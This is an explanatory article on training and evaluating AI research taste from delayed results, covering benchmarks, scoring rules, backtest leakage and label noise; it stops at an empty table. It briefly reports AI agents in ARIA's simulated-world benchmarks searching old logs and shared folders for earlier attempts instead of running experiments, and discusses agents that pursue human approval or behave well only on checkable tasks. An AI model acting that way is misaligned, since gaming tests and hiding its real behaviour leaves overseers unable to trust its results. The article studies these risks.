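# Training AI research taste on results that arrive late

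## What research taste is and why its feedback is slow

Research taste is the ability to judge which problem, idea or experiment to pursue before anyone knows how it will turn out. *Research Taste*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, defines it as the "intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". Scientists usually develop it over years, often with the help of a good supervisor. More recently, AI labs and universities have tried to measure and train it in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A common method is to ask a model to predict a study's result, wait for that result (or use one that is newer than the model's training data), and score the prediction.

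Training research taste on results depends on those results arriving. Some research decisions produce a result the same afternoon, others take five years, and some never produce one. It is still unclear how much judgment a model can learn from such late results, and even less clear whether that judgment would help with AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), where clear answers are rare.

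### Which problem, and which experiment

Researchers make many decisions that no procedure settles, such as which problem to choose, which odd result to look at again, which experiment would be conclusive, and when to give up on a favourite explanation. A broad definition of research taste, common among AI safety researchers, covers all of these decisions. It divides taste into strategic taste, which is judgment about which problem is worth working on, and tactical taste, which is judgment about which experiment to run on that problem and how to interpret the result.

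Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, make nearly the same distinction. They define taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but they measure only the last two. In their benchmark, the model proposes experiments and reads reports on them, while a fixed coding agent does all the programming so that the model's coding skill does not count. A model that matches the best human expert's result in half the computing time scores 2. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So AI has passed the recruited experts on tactical taste, at least on these eight tasks. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback, which probably makes the models look better than they would on other research.

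AI systems seem to lag in strategic taste. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested AI systems against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) points the other way. It compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the research that human communities went on to do, and found that the agents were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches people then pursued. The results conflict partly because *IdeaTaste* rewards resemblance to what humans did, so an approach that no human tried counts as a miss even if it would have worked.

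Differences in feedback are the usual explanation for why the two kinds of taste develop at different speeds. People learn taste much as a neural network learns, by guessing, seeing the answer and adjusting. A researcher who designs two experiments a week sees about a hundred answers a year. A researcher who chooses one project a year sees perhaps forty in a career, most of them years after the choice, when the reasons for it are hard to remember. Students get faster feedback by guessing what a mentor will advise before asking, or by reading a paper's methods and guessing its results before reading them. Both shortcuts have counterparts in model training. They also have known flaws, since mentors can be wrong and journals seldom publish failures.

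### One project from idea to reputation

The answers can be far apart, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a small team wants to make language models cheaper to train. It has three ideas and chooses to train the model on the easiest texts first and the hardest last.

By day three, the team has trained a tiny model this way, and its error on unseen text is 2% lower than with shuffled data. The result shows only that the error was lower once, with this code, this data and a model of this size. The team needs another week to repeat the run with other random starting points and see whether the first result was luck.

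In week six the team trains a model a hundred times larger, and the gain shrinks to half a percent. The team now knows how much of the effect remains at scale, which is closer to what it cared about, but this run cost perhaps a thousand times as much as the first.

In month five a conference accepts the paper. Three reviewers found it convincing enough, but none of them reran the experiments, so the acceptance is only indirect evidence that the effect is real.

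After a year, another group repeats the work with its own code and finds the gain on ordinary web text but not on computer programs. This replication shows which findings hold for language models and which were specific to the first team's setup.

By year three, other papers have cited the work 150 times, and one large lab orders its data this way. Only now can we begin to answer the strategic question of whether the ordering of data was worth studying. The answer is still unclear, since people also cite papers because the authors are famous or the topic is fashionable.

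When a team tries only one of three research ideas, nobody will learn whether it picked the best one unless somebody else happens to try the other two, because a choice is good or bad compared with its alternatives.

*Delayed ground truth* is a correct answer that exists only after an experiment, a replication or years of use by others. It becomes a *label* once somebody records it so that a prediction can be scored against it. A citation count is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality of interest. In the invented project, the early labels were clean and easy to get but concerned only small questions, while the late ones were relevant to the large question but also reflected many other factors.

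ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, builds a forecast of AI progress on a similar distinction. "Transfer" is how much of a small-scale gain survives at large scale, and "validity" is how well the thing measured tracks the thing wanted. Repeated experiments give feedback on transfer, so models can train on it. Validity is hard to measure and easy to game. The forecast assumes that AI judgment about transfer improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and judgment about validity by only half of one. AI that outdoes top human experts then arrives in February 2029. If both improve at the faster rate, the date moves up to June 2027. The half is a guess, and nobody should put weight on the month. But a single assumption about the slow kind of taste shifts the forecast by twenty months.

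### Why choosing becomes the bottleneck

Slow feedback on research choices matters more as the rest of research speeds up. Suppose a lab can run ten experiments a week and one idea in ten is good. If its staff come up with twelve ideas a week, about 1.2 of them are good. Picking ten at random selects one good idea on average, and perfect judgment selects 1.2, so taste adds little. If AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor) raise the supply to two hundred ideas a week at the same quality, random picking still selects one good idea on average, but perfect judgment selects ten.

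*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) responds to roughly that worry. It starts from the point that nobody can run hundreds of experiments just to see which ideas were good. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives a similar reason for studying how models judge AI safety proposals: some are far more important or tractable than others, and a poor first direction can waste a lot of time.

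Two OpenAI reports give some indication of how close real labs are to this situation. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though the supply of computing power had grown too. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, the mix of tasks changed in those months, so some of the rise may reflect researchers getting better at choosing what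 to delegate.

Deciding what to work on is still mostly a human job at OpenAI. High-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output when the company sorted that output by phase of research, and people still judged which ideas and results to pursue. *rTaste* (2026), a study of the small experiments that agents propose after reading a new paper, describes taste as close to the only step of empirical research that people have not delegated. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed in the autumn still complained about the agents' research judgment. This may not last. The same interviewees credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that humans would keep their edge in ideas.

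Research outside AI labs already has a queue of ideas waiting to be tested. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that included a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK. They reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Some evidence also counts against the bottleneck story. The evaluation nonprofit METR spent eleven weeks studying how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic and, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If poor judgment were about to hold back progress, METR might have seen signs of it. However, much of its evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, where weak strategic taste would hardly show. Outsiders also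 cannot fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it relied on most.

Good judgment matters more when computing power is scarce, because each wasted run uses up a larger share of what is available. This makes it hard to separate the two as limits on progress. OpenAI names computing power as one such limit, and one could argue that it, rather than judgment, is the scarce resource.

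### Three ways to train on a late answer

Once labels exist, there are a few standard ways to use them. All three start from a trained language model and adjust it further.

*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training on examples paired with their correct answers. The model reads "easy texts first" and "shuffled texts", along with the fact that the first won, and training makes that answer more likely for similar pairs. The study of comparative idea evaluation did this with small, 8-billion-parameter models on 11,488 idea pairs drawn from public benchmark leaderboards.

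In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes out an argument about which idea will win and picks one, and a program checks the pick against the recorded result. A correct pick earns a reward, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to it. Nobody has to write example arguments, which helps because experts often can't explain their own taste. But a bad argument that happens to pick the winner earns the same reward as a good one.

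A *reward model* is a model whose scores serve as the reward when training another model. One might train it on thousands of past pairs until it can score any new proposal, then use those scores to train a second model that writes proposals. The second model gets its feedback in seconds instead of years, but it learns to write whatever scores well, including proposals that the reward model scores too highly by mistake.

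### Reading the scores

Waiting three years to grade a model is impractical, so most tests are *backtests*, which use past events that fall after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends. For example, a model with a cutoff in December 2025 can predict the results of papers from March 2026, and its predictions can be checked immediately. If the cutoff is later than the papers, a correct prediction may just be memory. Two of the six models in *IdeaTaste* had cutoffs early enough to rule this out. The models from before 2026 matched more human ideas than the later ones, so memory gave no visible advantage in that case, though it might elsewhere.

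Some tests use probability forecasts. In *rTaste*, for instance, an agent proposes five small experiments and, before any are run, estimates the probability that each will meet a preset threshold. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. If an agent is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the experiments it gives a 70% chance will succeed. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the experiment succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

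A forecaster can beat a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better) without knowing which experiments are better than others. If only 30% of experiments succeed, a forecaster who predicts 30% every time scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 and is also perfectly calibrated.

*Rank correlation* measures that ability by comparing the model's ordering of several ideas with their true order. It runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). If the true order of five ideas is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model orders them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, it scores 0.8 on Spearman's version, the most common one.

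When a model compares two ideas at a time, the measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which it names the better idea. Random guessing scores 50% on average. Many language models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes last, so some researchers show every pair twice, once in each order, and count it as right only if the model picks the better idea both times. Under this rule, called *swap consistency*, random guessing scores ½ × ½ = 25% on average, so a score below 50% can still be better than chance.

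A model with no knowledge can score well below or well above that. If it picks the first option with probability p regardless of the ideas, it is right in both orders with probability p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. The table shows the results for four guessers with no knowledge, assuming that the length of a description is unrelated to the quality of the idea.

| Guesser | Plain pairs | Right in both orders | Same idea picked in both orders |
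|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a fresh coin each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Picks the first idea 80% of the time | 50% | 16% | 32% |
| Always picks the first idea | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer description | 50% | 50% | 100% |

So an untrained model that scores 16% may simply lean towards one position; it has not learned to prefer bad ideas. The last row shows that a trained model's score can rise from 25% to 50% entirely because its answers became more consistent, without any gain in taste. Dividing the third column by the fourth helps to tell the two apart, because it gives the model's accuracy on the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders. That accuracy is 50% for every guesser in the table that is ever consistent. A model that is right in both orders on 30% of pairs and consistent on 50% of pairs has an accuracy of 60% on the consistent ones, which is better than chance,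 though 30% alone looks like failure.

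## Proposals for training judgment on later results

If researchers learn taste much as neural networks learn, they have too little training data, because each finished project gives them only one example of a good or bad choice of problem. They can learn more from each example by writing down a prediction and later working out why it was wrong. A language model could instead learn from far more examples, since it can read about thousands of other people's finished projects in a day.

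Whether that would give the model taste depends on four premises:

1. Research outcomes follow regularities that a model can learn and apply before the result is in.
2. Developers can turn past outcomes into labels in bulk.
3. The labels carry enough information about whether the choice was good.
4. Judgment learned from the labels leads to better choices about new research.

If all four hold, training on late results should make a model better at choosing research. Otherwise, the model may still get better at predicting old papers, but nobody should expect better research from it.

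### What would prove the premises wrong

Research may be too unpredictable for a model to learn which projects will succeed. If a model trained on ten times as many outcomes as before and still did no better on new projects than a guesser who knows only the overall success rate, that would be strong evidence against learnable regularities. Regularities may also exist but stop holding over time, because each discovery moves a field a little further from the experiments the model trained on. To see how fast this happens, a developer can train on results up to 2022 and test on each later year separately. *Hakken* (2026), which describes a system for predicting relations between scientific concepts before anyone publishes them, uses separate future time windows in this way. A falling score is hard to interpret, though, because a change in a field's terminology can also lower it.

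Failures are harder to label in bulk than successes. The system in *Hakken* gets credit when a relation it predicted later appears in the literature, but an unconfirmed prediction isn't necessarily wrong, because the discovery may still come. The study therefore uses ranking measures and recall, the share of newly published relations that the system had predicted. If 100 new relations appear and the system had predicted 40 of them, its recall is 40%, whether it made 50 predictions or 50,000. Recall therefore doesn't penalize wrong predictions, which is a serious gap for teaching taste, since taste consists largely of turning ideas down. The premise would be false if careful checks of a random sample showed that the bulk labels were mostly wrong or left out nearly all the failures.

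Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) see the same difficulty in *Takeoff Forecast*, which estimates how fast AI would improve once it could do all the coding in AI research. They suggest training tasks such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, but admit that ground truth for such tasks seems "really hard to get". They see reason for optimism because some coding tasks have the same problem. No test can fully check whether code captures what a scientist wanted, so a method that worked there might work for research too. They still give a 30% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher needs new science, not just more engineering.

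Even a correct label may be weak evidence about the quality of the choice behind it, since a good idea can fail because of a bug and a bad one can succeed by luck. Luck averages out over enough labels, but bias does not. If the labels favour fashionable topics, a model trained on them will learn to favour those topics too, however many labels there are. To test for this, a developer could compare the labels with a slower and more trustworthy measure, such as whether an effect survives in much larger models. If training improves the model's predictions of the labels but not of the slower measure, the labels lack the information the developer wants the model to learn.

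A model can also be bad at choosing experiments even if it predicts their results well. Its training examples are mostly ideas that humans thought worth trying, whereas the ideas it chooses among may come from other AI agents and look quite different. And when it picks the ten highest-scoring ideas out of two hundred, it tends to pick ones it has overrated. The direct test is a randomised trial in which the trained model chooses half of a lab's experiments, an untrained copy chooses the other half, and the lab compares the results. If there is no difference after several hundred experiments, the training has not improved the lab's choices, however good the model's test scores are.

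*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers, used reinforcement learning to reward a model for a good Brier score on forecasts of world events. On new questions of the same kind, the model's probabilities became better calibrated, and it got better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. So training on late answers can improve a model's predictions, at least of events. But training a model on one aspect of truth-seeking was useless or harmful for another about half the time. Across different system prompts (standing instructions to a model), accuracy at forecasting was also uncorrelated with accuracy at judging academic papers. The prompts changed forecasting scores only slightly, though, so this is weak evidence about what training on research outcomes would do.

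### Taste as a multiplier on computing power

Whether the argument works matters to forecasters of AI progress because, in their models, good judgment has much the same effect as extra computing power.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (writing the code and running it). They estimate that an AI that codes better and much faster than any human would speed up coding about a hundredfold but progress in algorithms only fivefold, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to choose them. For an AI that also matches the best human researchers at everything else, including selection, they estimate that progress in algorithms would be twenty-five times faster, though both estimates of algorithmic progress rest heavily on intuition.

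The *AI 2027* scenario, which includes that forecast, estimates that a company's best researchers have about three times the research taste of its median researchers. If taken literally, this means the best researcher learns as much from ten experiments as the median one learns from thirty, so a company without the best researcher would need three times the computing power to keep up. By the same reasoning, a lab that spends $1 billion a year on experiments should be willing to pay up to $100 million for judgment that makes each experiment 10% more valuable, and that money could buy many labels. But there is very little data on how much researchers differ in taste, and one survey that forecasters have used to check their assumptions had twelve respondents.

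The successor to that forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), gives taste an even larger role. Once AI has automated coding, further gains in coding help less and less because the project runs short of computing power for experiments. Taste can still improve, and in this model better taste makes each experiment more valuable. In the fastest scenarios, better taste leads to AI with still better taste, and each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no further gains in coding or computing power. This "taste-only singularity" happens only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

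METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out superhuman research taste and uses 8 parameters, where the AI Futures Model uses 33. It still predicts, in the median simulation, that more than 99% of AI research and development will be automated by late 2032. If that is right, taste affects how soon very powerful AI arrives more than whether it does. The AI Futures Model assumes a rate at which taste improves, so it can't be used to determine whether training on late results would produce that improvement.

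### Four ways to get the answers

The quickest approach is to backtest the model on papers published after its knowledge cutoff. The developer can also use these papers for training, by rewarding correct predictions on the earlier ones and keeping the later ones for the test. Splitting the papers by date matters because otherwise a training paper from May may mention the result of a test paper from March. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest a more open-ended task, in which a model with a cutoff six months in the past predicts the most promising breakthroughs of those six months.

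Later knowledge can leak into a backtest through the papers a model retrieves or through what it remembers. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system of agents that propose research ideas, can retrieve only papers from before January 1, 2026, and its training and test targets all date from that day or later. But a model may remember a paper it isn't allowed to retrieve. To test for this, the developers gave each of five models the titles of ten target papers and asked what the papers contained. They still list remaining memorization as a limitation, and a check on ten papers per model can only catch leaks that are fairly common.

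*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains why it is hard to correct for such memories afterwards. The leak comes from text written after an event but before the model's cutoff, which may give away the answer without containing the test question. Comparing errors on questions that resolved before and after the cutoff doesn't isolate the leak, because the model's legitimate knowledge also varies with how far a question is from the cutoff. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on the earlier questions and 0.22 on the later ones (lower is better). If it would have scored 0.19 on the earlier questions without any leak, leakage accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.07 gap, but researchers can't calculate that share because they never observe the 0.19.

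Letting the model search the web exposes it to more information from after the cutoff date, even when the search engine filters by date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions with known answers. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer directly. This happens because site owners update old pages and sidebars link to newer stories. With leak-free pages, the forecasting model had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than always predicting 50%. With the leakiest pages it scored 0.10, which could be mistaken for excellent judgment. Frozen copies of the web with reliable dates would prevent most of this leakage.

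A developer can avoid leaks altogether by recording a model's predictions now and scoring them when the results arrive. The model gives a probability for each result, and the developer stores it unchanged with a date. A model that makes three-year predictions today will be long obsolete when the results arrive, so this approach suits testing better than training, except for results that arrive within weeks. Labs can also use results they never publish to test later models, because those results stay out of other developers' training data. However, a lab that runs only the experiments the model rated highly never finds out which ones it wrongly rated low, so the lab also has to run some of the low-rated ones.

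Developers can avoid the wait by training the model on small experiments. The model predicts what a small training run will show, and the developer runs it the same day and uses the result as a label. The developer can also run both options in a pair, which researchers almost never do in published work, and so learn what the alternative would have produced. However, a model can become very good at predicting one-hour experiments without learning which problems are worth a year of work.

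Experiments in simulated worlds take even fewer resources. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds speculative research, has built two benchmarks in which AI agents run experiments in such worlds to work out their hidden rules. No paper describes these rules, so the agents can't have read about them. But in early runs, some agents searched old logs and shared folders for previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. One of the benchmarks also gives each model three runs per world and counts only the best, so its scores overstate how reliably an agent chooses good experiments.

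The most ambitious proposal is to train a model only on old text and test whether it can make discoveries that came later. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has suggested using text only up to 1911. Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026) that the test is whether such a model could derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Some researchers have proposed adding a human team that acts as the model's laboratory and supplies data from any experiment that was feasible at the time.

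To run this test, a developer has to train a new model from scratch on text from before the cutoff. Telling an ordinary model to forget everything after 1911 isn't enough because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out, such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only indirectly linked to the question. Several groups have started training models on older text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931. They plan to ask such models for inventions that came soon after the cutoff, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

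Their early results are modest. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. When they showed the model examples of computer programs, it could write a few new ones, but all were single lines or small changes to the examples. Some later text also got into the training data, so the model has information about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and even some details of the United Nations and the division of Germany. This text usually comes from old books with modern introductions and documents with wrong dates.

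*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) looks for such leaks more systematically, by testing models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text got into the training data. A modern model chose the events, so the test could miss leaks about events that modern models can't name. Obscure leaks may matter more than famous ones for a test of discovery, because a single footnote about curved spacetime could spoil the 1911 test.

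A failure would also be hard to interpret. Old text is scarce, and much of it comes from poor scans. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A model of that strength might fail to find general relativity simply because it is bad at mathematics.

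The 1911 test also depends less on choosing a problem than it seems to. By 1911 Einstein had already published a calculation of how gravity bends light, so the model could find the right problem in its training data. And if the developer asks it for a new theory of gravity, the developer has chosen the problem, with a century of hindsight. The approach is also limited as a source of training labels, because there are few discoveries of this size and a list of them leaves out all the directions that looked equally good in 1911 but failed.

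### Clymer's training for truth-seeking

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) gives late answers a smaller role. A common worry is that if people grade alignment research they couldn't do themselves, the AI that produced it may learn to repeat their mistakes persuasively. To address this, Clymer proposes "training for truth-seeking", in which people grade how an agent forms its beliefs rather than whether they agree with those beliefs.

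The proposal is roughly that developers give agents research questions, and graders score how the agents respond to evidence and whether they notice important uncertainties. The graders should have no strong opinions on the questions, which could cover how student loan policies affect university enrolment but not whether to legalise guns. Developers train several agents in slightly different ways so that the agents don't all share the same bias. When a hard question comes up, such as whether to release a new model, the agents do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate one another and return a combined answer.

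In this scheme, developers use checkable answers only to test whether the training has worked, never to reward the agents. For example, they might withhold all data from after 2020, then see whether the agents make superhuman forecasts and rediscover key results in major fields. For alignment in particular, they could hold out the research from 2020 to 2025 and see how much of it the agents rediscover. Testing demands far less of the labels than training does. A few hundred good ones may be enough, and agents that never train on them can't learn their quirks, although some of that problem returns if developers keep adjusting the training until the agents pass. The expensive part is training a capable model without any text from after 2020.

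Good results on such a test would show that the agents can find the truth, but not that they will report it. Clymer accepts this and says that the plan fails if the agents are badly misaligned, for instance if they mainly pursue human approval. A commenter on the post argued that a model could distinguish original research from tasks that humans know how to evaluate, and behave well only on those tasks. Preventing this would require withholding so much knowledge from the model that it might be of little use for research.

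Another objection in that discussion was that AI has progressed mostly where feedback is frequent, while long projects give feedback rarely. Clymer's grading partly avoids this problem, because graders can score how an agent handles each piece of evidence long before the project ends. But rewarding the process may not improve the judgment. The fellowship project on truth-seeking tested a related reward, which gave a model credit for mentioning considerations that people had raised about a question. The model improved a great deal, even on other subjects and other measures, but most of the gain seemed to come from thinking of more considerations rather than from weighing them better. Training the same model on forecasting afterwards worked poorly.

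### Choosing experiments or judging other people's

Some critics doubt that anyone can learn taste by judging other people's experiments. They think people develop it by choosing a question, designing the experiment and dealing with the result, so a student who only carries out a supervisor's projects learns how to do that but doesn't develop taste. In a well-known parallel from animal research, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens that saw much the same things, but one kitten walked around while the other rode in a small gondola. The walking kitten learned to guide its movements by sight. The kitten in the gondola didn't stretch out its paws when someone lowered it towards a surface, and it failed to avoid visible drops.

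A similar argument applies to neural networks. Training mostly strengthens the parts of the network that helped produce the rewarded output. A model rewarded for picking the better of two finished ideas is trained to compare ideas, but not to think of a third or notice that a project isn't making progress. A good project for one researcher may also be a bad one for another with different skills. Human research records show what worked for humans, who write code slowly and can only run a few projects at once. An AI agent that can try a hundred variants overnight should probably make different choices.

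The best reply is that choosing includes judging. An agent that proposes five experiments still has to decide which one to run, and better judgment will improve that decision, wherever the judgment came from. A lab with two hundred ideas already queued may need only a model that can judge them. The model also isn't entirely passive during training, since reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning that the model wrote itself. People, too, learn a good deal from others' experience, as students do from their supervisors. But the reply doesn't answer the point about skills, since a model that learns only from human projects can't find out which projects suit it.

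ARIA's simulated worlds, or any setting where experiments are easy to run, would allow a test much like the one with the kittens. One copy of a model chooses experiments and learns from the results. A second copy predicts the same results and learns from them, but doesn't choose any experiments. Both then choose experiments in a new world. If the first copy does much better, labels from other people's research can't replace experience choosing experiments, however many labels a developer collects.

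## How noise and delay limit a training label

How many labels a developer needs depends partly on how often they are wrong. Suppose a model compares pairs of research ideas, and the recorded result names the wrong winner with probability e, because of a bug or an unlucky random seed. Call the model's true accuracy a. The model agrees with the record when both are right or both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

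measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the model's score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. So a model that picks the better idea 80% of the time scores 68%, and even a perfect model would score only 80%.

A developer who doesn't know the label error rate e can't work out the model's true accuracy a from its score. A model that scores 68% could be right 68% of the time if the labels are perfect, or 95% of the time if 30% of the labels are wrong. The developer can estimate e by running some of the experiments twice. Two runs produce different winners with probability 2e(1 − e), so if the winner changes in 32% of the repeated experiments, e is about 0.2. This only detects errors that vary from run to run, so it would miss a bug in shared code that produces the same wrong winner both times.

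### Random errors

Random label errors slow learning but don't change which model is best. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the same formula in terms of error rates. As long as the label error rate e is below one half, a more accurate model has a higher expected score, so a developer with enough labels can keep the model that agrees with them most often.

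Training needs more labels when the labels are noisy. A two-way label that is always correct carries at most 1 bit of information. If each label is wrong with probability e, it carries at most 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty about whether a given label is wrong. When e = 0.2, the limit is about 0.28 bits.

Label noise at rate e shrinks the gap between two models' measured accuracies by a factor of 1 − 2e, and the number of cases needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 2.8 when e = 0.2. Diochnos proves that this many labels suffice when the developer chooses among a finite number of models. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) gives a lower limit that, as e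 approaches one half, grows at the same rate, so no method can avoid this growth.

| Share of labels wrong (e) | Measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time | Most information per label | Labels needed, compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 bit | 1× |
| 10% | 74% | 0.53 bits | 1.6× |
| 20% | 68% | 0.28 bits | 2.8× |
| 30% | 62% | 0.12 bits | 6.3× |
| 40% | 56% | 0.03 bits | 25× |
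| 45% | 53% | 0.007 bits | 100× |

Cleaner labels usually cost more, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade quantity against quality. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studies this tradeoff under a range of labelling costs. For example, running each comparison three times and taking the majority result lowers the error rate e from 0.2 to about 0.1. The developer then needs 1.6 noisy labels to replace each clean one, instead of 2.8, but each label takes three runs, so the total rises from 2.8 runs to 4.8. If errors are random and new pairs are easy to find, it is therefore better to spend runs on labelling new pairs than on checking old ones.

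### Systematic errors

More labels don't help when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the idea that its inventors spent more time tuning always wins the comparison, but is really the better idea in only 80% of pairs. As in the worked case, 20% of the labels are wrong. But a model that always picks the more heavily tuned idea scores 100% on these labels, while a perfect judge of ideas scores 80%. More data only makes the model more likely to learn the tuning rule.

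Diochnos describes a worst case that Kearns and Li first proved. If an adversary can replace 9.1% of the training examples, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below 10%, however many examples it gets. The proof uses two rules that differ only on one type of case, which makes up 10% of the total. The adversary adds just enough contrary examples of that type for both labels to appear equally often, so the data look the same whichever rule is true. If the failures that journals leave out are mostly of one type, the effect on a model's judgment of that type could be similar, even though journals aren't adversaries.

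Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, measure the quality of rewards in reinforcement learning by J, the share of good answers that earn a reward minus the share of bad answers that do. If good and bad answers both get the wrong reward with probability e, J = 1 − 2e. In their theory, a smaller positive J slows training but does not change the final accuracy, while training with a negative J makes the model worse. They deliberately corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, and its accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

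The theory assumes that the checker makes fresh mistakes each time, but a wrong recorded label stays wrong whenever the model returns to the question. If the labels for one type of idea are wrong more than half the time, the model will learn the wrong lesson about that type, even if the labels are good on average.

Experiments differ on how much harm wrong labels do. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), replacing up to 30% of the correct answers with wrong ones did little harm in most settings, and even 70% did little harm to Qwen models (an open-weight family from Alibaba) on maths and science. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that some earlier claims of robustness relied on a mislabelled dataset, a well-known one in which at least 16% of the answers listed as wrong were right. After they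 removed these, a model trained entirely on wrong answers did 9% worse on a standard maths test than one trained on correct answers. With 10% wrong answers, the drop was only 1.5%, so the two studies' results are mostly consistent at low levels of noise.

Naturally occurring errors are probably a better guide to research labels than errors added on purpose. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a popular dataset of database queries and found errors in 62%. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. They also tested algorithms meant to compensate for noise, using maths problems with deliberately wrong answers, and found no real improvement over ordinary training. Several of the algorithms assume random errors, whereas real errors depend on the question. A tolerance of 70% wrong labels also can't carry over to pairs of ideas,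 because with only two options, labels that are wrong 70% of the time pick the worse idea more often than the better one.

### Forecasters trained on world events

World events are a good test of whether language models can learn from late and noisy answers, because there are many of them and most resolve within weeks. Their outcomes are noisy even when the records are accurate. If the best possible forecast gives a candidate a 70% chance, the other candidate wins 30% of the time, and a model that gave that forecast then gets a bad score.

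Developers deal with this by using a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Neither score corrects for wrong labels. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, a model that minimises its Brier score will learn to give an 80% chance to events that are certain.

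*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and 100,000 software-generated ones. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model and far fewer questions, and had another language model determine the outcomes from later news. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) turned news articles into questions with short free-form answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the model search for news itself and had it forecast the same event on several dates.

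| Work | Training questions | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
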